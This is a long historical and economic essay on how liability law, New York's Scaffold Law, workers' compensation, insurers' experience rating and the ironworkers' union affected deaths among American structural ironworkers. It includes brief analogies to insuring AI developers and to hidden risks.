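The number of states with laws limiting the three defences outside the railroad industry rose from seven to 23 between 1900 and 1911. In *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*, Fishback and Kantor (2000) trace how these laws, and court decisions in other states, changed employers' position.

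The connector's widow would have had a better case in Massachusetts. If the foreman had ordered the crew to leave out the second bolt, an 1887 law would have treated his fault as the employer's. After 1909, the connector's failure to test the beam would have reduced her damages rather than eliminated them. Washington State's supreme court ruled in 1902 that an employer who had left out a safeguard required by law could not argue that the worker had accepted the danger. In 1905 it went further, reasoning in effect that a machine that caused an accident must have lacked a necessary safeguard.

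Employers now found it hard to know what they owed. The Washington supreme court heard six employers' liability cases in 1904, 35 in 1905 and 53 in 1910. Across the country, non-railroad work accident cases in state supreme courts rose from 154 in 1900 to 490 in 1911. Insurance in Washington rose from 45 cents to $1.50 per $100 of payroll, even for a new factory with every safety device. After a 1910 law in Ohio, payments to the families of married men in one county rose by about 16 per cent, while an executive at the insurer Aetna estimated that premiums rose by between 100 and 500 per cent.

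Many employers tried to escape this uncertainty by asking workers to agree, before any injury, to accept fixed benefits instead of suing. Courts generally refused to enforce such contracts, so only legislation could make the exchange binding. Unions also disliked the existing system, because much of what employers paid in premiums went to insurers and lawyers. The American Federation of Labor backed workers' compensation in 1909, and the National Association of Manufacturers followed in 1911. Most states soon replaced suits against employers with fixed payments for every injury.

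It is hard to say whether the tougher lawsuits saved any ironworkers. The union's figure of one death per hundred members comes from 1911-12, after a decade of rising litigation, so the lawsuits had not made the trade safe. But there is no comparable figure for 1900, when the rate could have been even higher.

Railroads are a better test, because Congress kept lawsuits there and made them riskier for employers. Aldrich estimates that a 1908 federal liability law raised the cost of a worker's death from perhaps $200 to $2,000, and finds that death rates fell steadily after 1910. Some of the improvement began earlier, during the slump after the 1907 boom, and new equipment also helped. In coal mining, by contrast, economists who compared the main coal states found death rates about 20 per cent higher where employers' liability laws were in force. Miners were paid by the ton and worked alone,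 so those who expected compensation may have taken more chances, with no foreman near enough to stop them.

A building site is somewhere between the two. A foreman can see his crew, and planking a floor is cheap compared with watching every miner. But a small steel erector could also be judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay for all the harm he might cause, so even a very large verdict would not frighten him much.

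### Suing the owner

Workers' compensation generally stops an injured worker from suing his own employer, but he can still sue other firms. An ironworker on a modern tower usually works for a steel-erection subcontractor, whose insurer pays him fixed benefits if he is hurt. He can also sue the general contractor who runs the site or the owner who commissioned the building. These third parties set the budget and the deadline, and they usually have more money than the subcontractor.

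In most states the worker must prove that the owner or general contractor was negligent, but New York has a stricter rule. Its Scaffold Law, which dates from 1885 and is now section 240 of the state's Labor Law, requires owners and contractors to provide ladders, hoists, scaffolds and other equipment that properly protects people working at height. The strict liability that people now argue about came much later. New York's highest court held in 1948 that a worker's own carelessness was no defence, and an amendment in 1969 put the duty squarely on owners and general contractors.

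If the connector survived his fall today with losses of $2 million, and a jury thought him 30 per cent to blame, the award would depend on the rule:

- Under contributory negligence, he would get nothing.
- Under comparative negligence, the rule in most other states, he would get $1.4 million.
- Under the Scaffold Law, he would get $2 million if inadequate protection helped cause the fall.

Safety measures can affect liability under the Scaffold Law, although a May 2026 article in ENR argues that they don't matter. In *Blake v. Neighborhood Housing Services* (2003), the state's highest court ruled against a man who had failed to lock the extension on a sound ladder, because his own conduct was the only cause of the accident. Owners can also reduce what they pay by preventing falls.

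### Does the Scaffold Law save lives?

The threat of lawsuits could make builders safer because an owner who must pay for a fall has a reason to hire careful contractors and to pay for guardrails and nets. Every bidder in New York faces the same rule under the state's Scaffold Law, so a careful contractor loses less business to a careless one. In *Supporters, opponents of New York's Scaffold Law gear up for battle* (Brodsky, 2026), Charlene Obernauer of the New York Committee for Occupational Safety and Health says that workers have no power to make dangerous conditions safer themselves, so the law has to "disincentivize bad behavior". Representative Adriano Espaillat also defends the law as a way to protect public money, according to Construction Owners' *Espaillat* (2025). If a disabled worker recovers less from the owner, public programmes are likely to pay for more of his care.

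The evidence that the threat of lawsuits made builders safer is weak. Supporters of New York's Scaffold Law, which makes owners and contractors liable for many falls, have cited a report from the Center for Popular Democracy, an advocacy group allied with unions. *Fatal Inequality* (2013) found that Latino and immigrant workers made up a disproportionate share of those who died in falls in New York. This is a good reason to worry about who bears the danger, but it can't show that more workers would die without the law.

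Opponents of the law have cited a 2013 study from the Rockefeller Institute of Government, part of the state university system, which concluded that the law was associated with more injuries. Campaigners for reform paid for the study. Its conclusion could be right if owners who expect to pay anyway give up on precautions, or if workers take less care. But injured workers are more likely to report an accident when they can expect compensation, so a state with generous rules can record more injuries without being more dangerous. Deaths are harder to hide or invent, but a single state has too few each year to detect a modest effect.

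Opponents also point to Illinois, which repealed a similar law in 1995 without an obvious rise in accidents. This is some evidence against the strongest claims for the New York law. But the national death rate among ironworkers fell by about half between 1992 and 2001, and an improvement that large could easily hide some harm from the repeal.

### What it costs

The case that the law raises costs is stronger, although most of the numbers come from people who want to change it. The Building Trades Employers' Association, which represents general contractors, estimates that insurance takes 8 to 10 per cent of construction costs in New York and 2 to 4 per cent in states with comparative negligence, according to The Real Deal (2026). Brodsky reports an industry claim that insurance costs are 500 per cent higher in New York than elsewhere. That would make them six times as high, while the Association's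 figures imply at most five times.

The law probably doesn't explain the whole difference. NYHC (2025), a housing coalition that wants an exemption from absolute liability, also blames large jury awards and the general cost of litigation. Opponents of the law say that organised groups of lawyers and doctors stage accidents and arrange unnecessary surgery to win payments. Such fraud would raise premiums without making anyone safer.

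A rough calculation gives the law's cost per life saved, leaving aside any other benefits. Suppose a $100 million building takes 400 full-time years of work. At the national construction death rate of 9.2 per 100,000, the expected number of deaths is about 0.037. If the rate would be twice as high without the law, the law saves about 0.037 lives per building. If the law also accounts for the whole gap in insurance costs, it adds $4 million to $8 million per building, or $110 million to $220 million for each life saved.

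This overstates the cost, because some of the money goes to injured workers and the law may also prevent many nonfatal injuries. But it suggests that prevented deaths alone can't justify the extra premiums. The better argument for the law is that it compensates people who would otherwise bear terrible losses, and perhaps prevents some of those losses.

### The fight over reform

Attempts in Albany to change the law have repeatedly failed. As speaker of the state Assembly, Sheldon Silver refused to allow a vote on a bill to introduce comparative negligence, according to NYREJ's *Labor Law*. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general municipal law* (2025), introduced in September, would limit liability only in Nassau and Suffolk counties. Assemblyman Andrew Molitor proposed full repeal in January 2026. His bill never left committee, but he plans to try again.

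Reformers think they now have a better chance, because housing costs have become a central political issue. Clark (2026), in *Hochul eyes 141-year-old Scaffold Law in housing push*, reported in September that Governor Kathy Hochul's administration might consider changes. Hochul had signed limits on damages in car accident cases that summer, and she won another term in November. But her spokeswoman told Brodsky in mid-November that there was no proposal to announce and that the governor would set out her agenda in January. Some unions, the state's trial lawyers and law firms that bring Scaffold Law claims are campaigning against any change, and cite two recent fatal accidents, in Brooklyn and on a Long Island bridge. The trial lawyers have a financial interest in keeping the law, as builders and insurers have in weakening it. Silverman (2026), in *New York at the Crossroads*, argues for ending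 absolute liability in a paper for the Empire Center, a conservative-leaning think tank. He is a partner at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a firm known for defending companies against lawsuits.

The other route is through Congress, where Representative Nick Langworthy's Infrastructure Expansion Act would apply comparative negligence to New York projects that receive federal money. A coalition of nearly 50 business, labour and civic groups supports the bill, according to ConstructConnect. The real estate journal NYREJ notes that most private housing would stay under the existing law. If the bill passed, researchers could compare how often workers fell on federally funded and private projects in the same city, since the two would follow different rules.

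## What changed when employers and insurers had to pay for every death?

Under workers' compensation, the widow of the connector who fell in 1905 would have received a fixed share of his wages for several years from his employer's insurer because he died at work, without having to prove anything about the missing planks or the single bolt. In exchange, she would have lost the right to sue the employer. Most American states made this change between 1911 and 1921, and it raised the cost of a death several times over. The change probably made building somewhat safer, but most of the evidence comes from other industries, and small contractors had much less reason to improve safety than large ones.

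### New York's first law

In 1897, Britain made employers in certain dangerous trades pay for accidents regardless of fault. New York copied the idea in 1910, on the advice of a state commission, and made compensation compulsory in eight dangerous kinds of work. The commission expected employers to add the cost of accidents to their prices, so that the public would share it. It also thought men in dangerous trades could not, in practice, buy enough insurance for themselves.

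The state's highest court struck the law down on 24 March 1911, in a case between a worker and a railroad. Judge Werner (1911), in *Earl Ives, Respondent, v. The South Buffalo Railway Company, Appellant*, wrote that making a blameless employer pay meant taking one man's property and giving it to another. He conceded that the economic case for reform was strong, but thought only a change to the constitution could allow it. He also wrote that a legislature could order employers to guard their machines and punish those who didn't, but that this law "does nothing to conserve the health, safety or morals of the employees", because even the most careful employer would have to pay.

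But a careful employer has fewer accidents to pay for. Under the old rules, a builder who had already taken due care gained little in court by doing more. Under the new ones, any further precaution that prevented a death also saved him the compensation. Werner's point still holds for a builder who pays a flat insurance premium, because his bill is the same however many men he loses.

New York amended its constitution and passed a second compulsory law in December 1913. Employers became liable under it in July 1914, according to *Workmen's Compensation Law of the State of New York* (1914). Most other states avoided the constitutional problem by letting employers choose whether to join, but an employer who stayed out lost the three common-law defences. The US Supreme Court later upheld compulsory laws too. Aldrich counts 44 states adopting compensation between 1911 and 1921, while Fishback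 and Kantor count 43. By 1930 only Arkansas, Florida, Mississippi and South Carolina lacked it.

### Why all three groups expected to gain

Employers wanted to escape unpredictable verdicts, but compensation would cost them more on average. They accepted it partly because they could recover some of the cost by paying lower wages. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) compared wages across states as the laws came in. In coal mining, hourly earnings fell by about $1.72 for every extra dollar of expected benefits, enough to cover the insurers' overheads as well. In lumber, they fell by between 69 cents and $1.04.

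In building, by contrast, Fishback and Kantor found no sign that compensation lowered wages. They looked at union wage scales for 13 building occupations in 77 cities between 1907 and 1913. The result may be partly because union contracts ran for two or three years and the first laws were still new. But if it is right, builders in union cities either paid for compensation themselves or charged it to owners in their bids. Raising bids would have been easier than under the old system, because rivals had to insure their men too.

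Workers could gain from workers' compensation even where their wages fell, because they had trouble buying accident insurance themselves. Insurers couldn't tell careful men from careless ones, and feared that those most likely to get hurt would be the most eager to buy. In 1919 the insurer Aetna limited some coal miners to a death benefit of $250, while a doctor could buy $10,000 of cover. Only a tenth of the 7,475 working-class households in a federal survey of 1917-19 had an accident policy. Families saved instead, and Fishback and Kantor found that they saved less in states with higher compensation benefits, which suggests they had been saving in place of insurance they couldn't get.

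Insurers gained a large new market. Commercial premiums for workers' compensation rose from nothing in 1911 to $114 million in 1920, although seven states made employers use a state fund and ten others ran funds that competed with private firms. Fishback and Kantor estimate that premiums for the older liability insurance fell by only $41.5 million.

Compensation also gave large employers less reason to fight each claim. Fishback (2006) points out in *The Irony of Reform* that a negligence case was all or nothing, and that losing one could set a precedent. Most compensation disputes were about how badly a man was hurt or what his wage had been.

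### The new price of a death

Many states based their death benefits on New Jersey's law of 1911. It gave a widow with children 45 per cent of her husband's wage, within limits of $5 and $10 a week, for up to 300 weeks, plus $100 for the funeral. Fishback and Kantor calculate that, for a man on the national average wage, these payments were worth $1,840 at the time of his death, or about two and a half years' pay. In New York and four other states the benefit was worth more than five years' pay. Under the old system the average had been about half a year's pay. In 1915, only 3 per cent of bereaved families in Ohio and 9 per cent in Connecticut received nothing.

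Ironworkers earned more than average, so the weekly limit affected them. If a man earned $27 a week, 45 per cent of his wage would be just over $12, but the limit would reduce his widow's payment to $10. Discounted at 5 per cent, her payments would be worth about $2,700, or about two years of his pay.

Suppose a New Jersey contractor employed fifty such men, lost one in a hundred each year, and could halve the deaths by planking the floors. The planks would save a life every four years. Under the old system, that would have saved the contractor about $190 a year in payments to families. Under the new law, it would save whoever paid the claims about $680 a year in benefits. It would also spare the families losses of between $3,400 and $6,800 a year, counting each death as ten to twenty years' pay. So compensation more than tripled the savings for whoever paid the claims, but those savings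 were still far smaller than the families'. Any injuries the planks prevented would add to the savings under either system.

Not every death cost this much. Benefits went to dependants, and many states exempted firms with fewer than five workers. In New York, when a worker died without dependants, the insurer owed no family benefits. From 1916 it had to pay $100 into a state fund for disabled workers, according to *Workmen's Compensation Law of the State of New York* (1916). The death of a young single man with no dependants therefore cost little, and a builder who considered only cost would have given such men the most dangerous work.

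### Safety departments in large firms

Aldrich thinks these laws, together with tougher employers' liability, began the long decline in American work accidents. Once a death cost a railroad about ten times as much as before, large firms began to treat safety like any other business problem. They set up safety departments run by engineers, looked for hidden dangers, put guards on machines, and formed safety committees of workers and managers. In 1913 companies founded the National Safety Council to share what they learned.

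Steelmaking, an industry of large plants, shows the pattern. According to Aldrich, its death rate fell by about two-thirds, from 0.40 per million hours in 1910-13 to 0.13 in 1937-39. That is equivalent to a fall from 80 to 26 per 100,000 full-time workers. Across manufacturing, the injury rate fell by 38 per cent between 1926 and 1939. Aldrich credits compensation with only part of these declines. Fewer workers changed jobs, so fewer were inexperienced, and electric power replaced dangerous belts and shafts and improved the lighting.

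The steel mills' death rate fell by about 4 per cent a year, close to the best estimate of the decline for ironworkers between 1911-12 and 1950. That could mean compensation made building sites safer as well as mills. But many steel-erection firms were too small to have a safety department, so something else, such as a more experienced workforce, may have made both kinds of work safer.

### Factories, coal mines and building sites

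Researchers have tested the effect of compensation more directly by comparing states before and after they adopted it. Fishback and Kantor review a study by James Chelius, who used death certificates from 26 states between 1900 and 1940. Chelius counted deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles, because 87 per cent of such deaths happened at workplaces. He found that the death rate fell when states adopted compensation. David Buffum later reanalysed the data with more control variables. Some versions of his analysis showed the same reduction, but in others it was smaller and could have been due to chance.

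In coal mining, death rates rose. Fishback compared 23 coal states from 1903 to 1930 and found death rates 28 per cent higher where compensation was in force. Buffum, with a slightly different sample, found them 19 per cent higher. Better reporting could explain part of this, but deaths are harder to hide than injuries. Fishback and Kantor put more weight on a problem that had also existed under the liability laws. Men paid by the ton took more chances when they were out of a foreman's sight. A mine foreman might walk all day to visit sixty men, while a factory foreman could see sixty in two hours. Mine owners found it cheaper to pay the extra claims than to hire enough foremen to prevent them.

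Building resembled manufacturing in some ways. Ironworkers were not generally paid by how much steel they put up, so workers' compensation gave a connector little reason to hurry. A fall would probably kill him, so he had a strong reason to avoid one however much his widow would receive. His foreman could also watch him.

But the danger on a steel frame moved every day, as it did in a mine. A factory owner could buy a saw guard once and use it for years, while a steel erector had to move his planks at every floor, then start again on a new site with a different crew. Coal owners also had insurers or state funds that checked on them and charged safer mines lower premiums, but mining deaths still rose.

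Compensation probably affected large building firms much as it did manufacturers, but more slowly, and had little effect on small firms. No surviving series of ironworkers' deaths covers the years just before and after 1914, so nobody can check this directly. The 1929 complaint that safe builders lost out in bidding suggests the response was slow, because most states had already had compensation for more than a decade.

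### How a premium responds to accidents

Compensation gives a builder a reason to prevent deaths only if deaths on his own sites cost him money. A large enough firm can prove it has the means to pay claims itself, and it then bears the whole cost. Most firms buy insurance instead, so for them the effect depends on how the insurer sets the premium.

The insurer puts each kind of work, such as steel erection, in a class and sets a rate per $100 of wages from that class's past claims. At a rate of $10, an average firm with a payroll of $5 million pays a premium of $500,000. Experience rating multiplies this premium by a modifier based on the firm's own record, which is 1.0 for an average firm. With the same payroll, a safer firm with a modifier of 0.8 pays $400,000, and a more dangerous one with a modifier of 1.4 pays $700,000. If the two bid for the same work, the safer firm has a cost advantage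 of $300,000 a year.

In simplified form, the modifier is

M = 1 + Z × (A − E) ÷ E

A is the cost of the firm's claims over a recent period, often three years, and E is the cost an insurer would expect from an average firm with the same payroll and kind of work. Z is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the insurer gives to the firm's own record. Small firms get a low weight because their records depend so much on luck. The table compares two imaginary steel erectors, each with a death that costs its insurer $300,000.

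| | Large erector | Small erector |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payroll | $5 million | $200,000 |
| Standard premium at $10 per $100 | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected claims over three years | $900,000 | $36,000 |
| Weight on own record (Z) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Modifier after three years without a claim | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Extra premiums over three years because of the death | $250,000 | $25,000 |

The large firm pays back most of the cost of the death, while the small one pays back a twelfth and other firms' premiums cover the rest. So preventing one death saves the large firm ten times as much in premiums as it saves the small one. Even a perfect record lowers the small firm's premium by only $1,000 a year. Real formulas are more complicated and often limit how much a single large claim can count, which weakens the incentive most for deaths.

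Some systems also limit the modifier itself. One Canadian plan described in the Association of Workers' Compensation Boards of Canada's *Experience Rating* (2024) allows a discount of at most 20 per cent and a surcharge of at most 40 per cent, the same range as in the two bidders example. A firm that already pays the maximum surcharge won't pay a higher rate if another worker dies.

These problems were worse in the early years. Insurers in the 1920s set rates fairly well for whole industries but, as Fishback and Kantor note, adjusted them less accurately for single firms. Aldrich writes that small companies paid essentially the same premium whatever their accident rate, and that the laws therefore had little effect on them. Short building jobs added to the problem because the premium usually went up after the building was finished, so a contractor who set up a company for one tower and then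 closed it might never pay the increase.

As deaths become rarer, insurers also learn less from a firm's record of them. At the rate of 1911-12, a firm with fifty ironworkers would lose a man every two years, so a few years of claims would help distinguish a dangerous firm from a safe one. At the 2024 rate, it would lose one about every fifty years. An insurer now has to judge such a firm mainly by its less serious injuries. Insurers of AI developers would face a harder version of this problem if the worst harms had never happened before.

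### Insurers as engineers

An insurer that can't judge a builder by his record can inspect the site. It has a financial reason to, because it keeps the money left over if there are fewer claims than it expected when it set the premium. The insurers' Workmen's Compensation Service Bureau had one department for accident prevention, inspection and "merit classification", and offered free expert advice to architects and engineers planning new buildings. Its standards covered matters such as a building's height and fireproofing, and they suited factories better than building sites, which changed every week.

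Engineers at the Travelers Insurance Company wrote *Safety Engineering Applied to Scaffolds* (1915), a manual of more than 300 pages, mainly from what they had seen on inspections. They complained that builders thought anybody who could drive nails could put up a scaffold. Some contractors forgot to allow for scaffolds in their bids, then made them out of whatever they could find on the site. City building codes ignored scaffolds or treated them superficially, and American technical books contained almost nothing about them.

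The manual gave instructions for poles, bracing, guardrails, boards to stop tools from falling, wire netting, and roofs over men working below. The engineers had trouble finding good photographs, because a scaffold with excellent bracing might have no guardrails. They used several from Germany, where building associations already published safety pamphlets. They believed that a growing share of American scaffolds were reasonably safe, but they had few statistics and relied partly on newspaper reports of accidents.

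A similar change had happened in Britain a few years earlier. Thatcher (1907), a building surveyor, wrote that builders had thought scaffolding unworthy of study until the compensation act of 1897 and the factory act of 1901 brought it more attention. He credits both laws, so his remark doesn't show how much compensation did by itself. Still, the two books are some evidence against Werner, because in both countries the people who designed and inspected scaffolds began to take them more seriously once accidents cost employers more.

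It is much less clear how many builders followed the advice, or how much it helped ironworkers. The Travelers Insurance Company's *Life Lines And Safety Belts*, part of another building manual, argues that belts tied to strong lines could prevent many serious accidents. But steelworkers could seldom use them early in building a frame, because they had to keep moving and a line could trip or hold a man at the wrong moment. Insurers also gave steel erectors simpler advice, such as stopping work in high wind or when the beams were frosty. Their engineers could do less for connectors, who worked before platforms were in place, than for platform workers such as bricklayers and painters.

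### Screening contractors

Many large owners and general contractors now also ask bidders for their modifier, and some refuse to consider a firm above 1.0. Losing a contract this way can cost a firm far more than the higher premium. If a steel erector expects to make 5 per cent on a $20 million contract, losing it costs $1 million, while a modifier of 1.4 would add $200,000 a year to its premiums. Screening also gives owners some influence over how steel erectors treat ironworkers, even if the owners never employ any.

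The modifier is a crude test, however. A new firm has no record, and in the example above a small firm with no claims scores 0.95, while a large firm can have some claims and still score 0.8. The modifier is also a poor guide to the risk of death. *True costs of construction accidents*, using figures from the early 1990s, puts the total cost of a death in American construction at about $780,000 and of a disabling injury at $27,000, with some 2,000 deaths and 300,000 disabling injuries a year. By those figures, deaths accounted for only about 16 per cent of the cost. The true share was probably lower, because the federal census found fewer than half as many deaths. A contractor could therefore lower his modifier a good deal by preventing back injuries, without making a fatal fall any less likely.

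Workers' compensation premiums for ironworkers, bricklayers and carpenters had also risen over the previous eight years, which gave contractors a stronger reason to improve safety just before the ironworkers' death rate began its steep fall in the 1990s. But the death rate for construction as a whole hardly changed in those years, even though premiums had risen in other trades too. Higher premiums may have helped, but they alone can't explain why ironwork improved so much more.

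### Modern estimates

The economists Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi (1989) made the most direct estimate of how many deaths compensation prevents. They combined a 1982 survey of American households with federal figures on deaths in different jobs, and found that death rates were lower where benefits were higher. This suggests that the pressure on employers outweighed any carelessness among workers. They estimated that death rates would have been more than 20 per cent higher without compensation.

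That is a large effect for one policy, but small compared with the fall in the ironworkers' death rate. If the death rate would be 20 per cent higher without compensation, then compensation cuts it by about 17 per cent, and it would take about 18 successive cuts of that size to produce a 26-fold fall. The effect could have been bigger in 1912, because builders had yet to take many simple precautions, or smaller, because premiums followed a firm's own record less closely.

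The estimate has other weaknesses. It covers all kinds of work, and states with generous benefits may differ from others in ways that also affect safety. Every state had a compensation law by 1982, so the figure for a country without one is an extrapolation.

Bruce and Atkins (1993), in *Efficiency Effects of Premium-Setting Regimes under Workers' Compensation*, studied death rates in Ontario's construction and forestry industries when they moved from flat premiums to experience rating. They expected firms to spend more on safety once their own claims affected their premiums, and the death rates strongly supported this. Something else could have changed in Ontario at the same time, but this is the best evidence that the way insurers set premiums affects safety on building sites. It also fits Aldrich's view that flat premiums had weakened the early laws.

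Critics of experience rating object that it rewards firms for fewer claims, not necessarily fewer accidents. A contractor can dispute an injured man's claim, press him not to report the injury, or bring him back to light work before he has missed a day. Injured Workers Online's *experience rating*, from a Canadian campaign group, adds that firms can give the most dangerous work to temporary workers and so keep the accidents off their records. The objection is serious for studies that count claims. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating design differences lead to different outcomes in Ontario and B.C* (2016) reports that claims fell further in Ontario and stayed down longer in British Columbia, but either result could partly reflect less reporting of injuries.

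Underreporting is less of a problem for the studies by Moore and Viscusi and by Bruce and Atkins, because a firm can't easily hide a death. But a firm can still keep deaths off its own record by subcontracting the dangerous work. A general contractor who hires a subcontractor to erect the steel may have an excellent experience modifier because the men most likely to fall work for another company. If that company is small, its premium will hardly change when one of them dies in a fall.

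## What did the ironworkers' union do about the danger?

For decades the ironworkers' union seems to have put most of its effort into pay, hours and control of jobs, even though its members had a stronger reason than any insurer to want fewer deaths. It formed a national safety committee only in 1962. Its later work on training and safety rules probably saved lives, but no study shows how many.

### Death benefits and higher wages

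Local unions of bridgemen joined to form the International Association of Bridge and Structural Ironworkers in 1896. By 1901 it had 27 locals and 6,000 members, according to ExplorePAHistory. The union paid death benefits to members' families and fought for higher wages, but neither made the work safer.

Lyons, the union's president in the 1970s, said that "safety alone was the greatest motivating factor" in its founding, after a bridge collapse in Kentucky killed 40 men. He said this at a safety awards ceremony some eighty years later, but he could be right. Men may form a union because their work is killing them, then find it easier to provide for widows than to change how contractors put up steel.

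Deaths were common even where the union was strong. Its Chicago local had persuaded the city's steel erectors to hire only union men. *A History of the Iron Workers Union*, the union's own account, reports that in 1905 accidents killed 23 of the local's 880 members, totally disabled 17 and injured 83 more. The death rate of 2.6 per cent was well over twice the rate for the whole union in 1911-12, a difference too large to be due to chance.

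The Chicago figures also cast doubt on Lyons's claim that a man once worked about seven years before an accident killed or disabled him. About one member in seven was killed or hurt in 1905, but only one in 22 was killed or totally disabled. Seven years may have been the average time before an injury of any kind. If so, accidents forced far fewer men out of the trade than Lyons's figure implies.

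Higher wages did little to make up for the danger, at least in New York. Luke Grant, who investigated the union for the US Commission on Industrial Relations in 1915, found that New York wages rose from 50 cents an hour in 1902 to about 56 cents in 1914. This was a 12 per cent increase, while consumer prices rose by about 15 per cent. The union did better in Chicago, where its members earned 65 cents by 1910.

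The union's campaign for shorter hours may have done more for safety. At the 1906 convention, locals asked to raise pay from 45 to 50 cents an hour and to cut the workday from nine hours to eight. With both changes, a man would have worked an hour less each day for almost the same daily pay, $4.00 instead of $4.05. If every hour was equally dangerous, his yearly risk of dying on the job would have fallen by a ninth.

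The members may also have minded the danger less than other workers. A researcher for the commission wrote that ironwork "hardly attracts the home-loving married man". Men who couldn't bear the risk left or never joined, so those who voted on the union's demands were the most willing to accept it. John McNamara, the union's secretary-treasurer, said members read of workmates' deaths so often that they grew used to them, and that he hadn't realised what such a death meant until he sat at his own brother's deathbed.

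### The war over the open shop

From 1905, the union spent much of its energy fighting the National Erectors' Association, a group of large steel-erection firms, over who could work on the steel. In 1906 the association adopted the "open shop", meaning that the firms would no longer agree to hire only union members. The largest firm, American Bridge, belonged to U.S. Steel.

American Bridge had come close to a settlement. Its president offered to use only union ironworkers, at union wages, on its own contracts and on work it sublet. In return, the union had to give up its claim to one tube mill that another U.S. Steel company was building near Pittsburgh. The Pittsburgh local refused, and the national union turned the offer down. Samuel Gompers, who led the American Federation of Labor, later called the rejection one of the three most costly blunders American labour had made in recent years.

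Employers hired spies and strikebreakers and obtained court orders against strikes. Some of the union's leaders turned to dynamite. According to the union's history, there were between 87 and 150 bombings at work sites from 1908 to 1911. In October 1910 a bomb at the *Los Angeles Times*, a newspaper hostile to unions, killed 21 people. McNamara's brother James pleaded guilty to murder the next year, and McNamara pleaded guilty to a separate bombing. In 1912 a federal jury convicted 38 men, including the union's president, over the wider campaign.

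In the year when accidents killed one in every hundred members, many of the union's leaders were defending themselves in court. The dispute also made it harder to improve safety on open-shop sites, because an ironworker there who refused to walk an icy beam had no union agreement to protect his job.

### Why there was only one safety strike

Between 1881 and 1900, strikes reached more than 40,000 building-trades establishments, but only one of those strikes was for better safety arrangements. Linder's comparable figure for coal and coke is seven among 15,000 establishments, so safety strikes were about twenty times as common there, though still very rare. The building figure covers all the building trades, and the ironworkers' national union existed for only the last five of the twenty years.

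Hourwich thought unions felt too weak to demand expensive safety equipment while so many immigrants and unemployed men could take their jobs. But unions were strong enough to strike tens of thousands of establishments, and higher wages cost employers money too. The Chicago local's death rate is also hard to explain by weakness alone, since that local was among the strongest in the country.

Perhaps members preferred the money. A raise is certain and comes every week, while a safer floor helps only the few men who would otherwise have fallen, and nobody knows beforehand who they are. A raise is also easier to enforce, because every man can count his pay. Somebody has to check the planks on every new floor, and a foreman who is behind schedule has a reason to leave them out. A union might therefore bargain for pay first even if its members cared a lot about safety.

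The strike figures may also miss some action over safety. Lyons said the union drew up General Working Rules, sent them to every local, and told members not to work anywhere in the country under conditions worse than the rules allowed. He said the rules led to strikes and stoppages, but gave no dates or numbers. Federal officials might not have counted a crew's refusal to go up for a morning, and might have recorded a longer safety dispute under another cause.

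The union faced another obstacle at the Quebec Bridge, which a Canadian local was helping to build in 1907. On 6 August many of the men struck over poor working conditions. They also objected that the company deducted travel costs from the wages of any man who quit. They voted 40 to 36 to return and went back on the 10th. Later that month engineers noticed that some of the steel was buckling. According to the union's history, nobody told the men, and the general foremen ignored the engineers' orders and kept the work going. The bridge collapsed on 29 August, killing fifty of the union's members.

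The men might well have refused to go out on the bridge if they had known what the engineers knew. Workers can't use their power to stop a job if employers hide the danger from them, and the same would be true of an AI developer's staff. At its convention the next month, the union passed a resolution of sympathy and set aside a page of its proceedings as a memorial.

### The turn to safety

According to Lyons, employers accepted the union's working rules "bit by bit, point by point". The union formed its own safety committee in 1962, sixty-six years after its founding. Employers then asked to work with it, and by 1977 a joint committee was meeting four times a year. Lyons admitted the two sides disagreed more often than they agreed, but they sometimes went to OSHA together to ask for a rule or oppose one.

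Unions also helped write the 1970 act that created OSHA, according to *What we can learn about workplace safety from organized labor* (Peter Grant, 2021), though it is unclear how much of this the building trades did. They had good reason to want a national law, because non-union rivals could underbid any employer that a union made pay for nets and planks. Linder argues that only a federal standard could stop this. Non-union competition was growing in the 1970s. The issue of the union's magazine that printed Lyons's speech also reported that nearly one in five heavy industrial jobs in western states was non-union.

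The building trades also set up a four-week safety course for union and employer representatives, which had trained about 250 people by 1977. Apprenticeship probably reached many more workers. An apprentice can learn the dangerous parts of the job from a skilled worker before trying them. A contractor who hires men for a few months has little reason to pay for this training, because the next contractor will get most of the benefit. A union doesn't have this problem, because it trains men for the whole trade.

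The union's safety work was far from finished. Lyons called ironwork "a safe trade" but said in the same speech that its workers' compensation rates were about three times the average for construction. The steepest recorded fall in deaths came in the 1990s, and the union's safety director gave some of the credit to joint training. He had an interest in saying so, but the timing, at least, supports crediting the training more than it supports crediting the union's early campaigns.

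### Why ironworkers resisted harnesses and hard hats

The union's members often disliked safety equipment. In the summer of 1987 the photographer Carl Glassman photographed ironworkers building a 40-storey tower opposite his New York apartment. None wore a harness, and some had no hard hat. Jim Rasenberger, who wrote a book about the city's ironworkers, told Glassman that connectors found harnesses restrictive because they had to get out of the way when wind caught a piece of steel on the crane. He also said the men he knew "hated safety measures" and didn't want anyone telling them what to do.

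Lyons defended part of this resistance on safety grounds. He supported tying men to the steel where they were working when practical, but he thought a rope on a man walking between work points would be more dangerous than no rope. Crews could hang nets only in some places, and putting up outriggers, supports that stick out beyond the frame, could be riskier than erecting the steel itself.

These objections were reasonable for the equipment of the time, but death rates from 2001 suggest that harnesses would have had to add a lot of danger to outweigh the falls they prevented. That year, falls killed ironworkers at a rate of 66.8 per 100,000, and everything else killed them at a rate of about 9. Even if harnesses had doubled the risk from swinging steel and all other causes, they would have saved lives overall by preventing one fatal fall in seven. The balance could be worse for connectors,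 who work closest to the moving steel. And if Lyons was right that a rope made walking a beam more dangerous, harnesses might also have caused some falls.

Some workers also distrusted safety rules because an employer could use them to get rid of union supporters. In the late 1970s Daniel Construction, a large non-union builder, fired several men who had signed union cards, citing safety violations. One wore his hard hat backwards, with goggles on, while cutting steel with a torch. Another was a welder who wasn't wearing safety glasses, although his shield had safety glass in it. A labour board judge ordered the company to reinstate 18 ironworkers with back pay, and the company said it would appeal.

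Rasenberger dates the change in habits to the early 2000s, when federal rules became stricter and large construction companies began enforcing safety more firmly. Union members may therefore have been slower to adopt harnesses than they would have been to accept a pay rise. But most of the recorded fall in deaths had already happened by then, so getting connectors to wear harnesses can't explain much of that earlier improvement.

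### The walkout in Las Vegas

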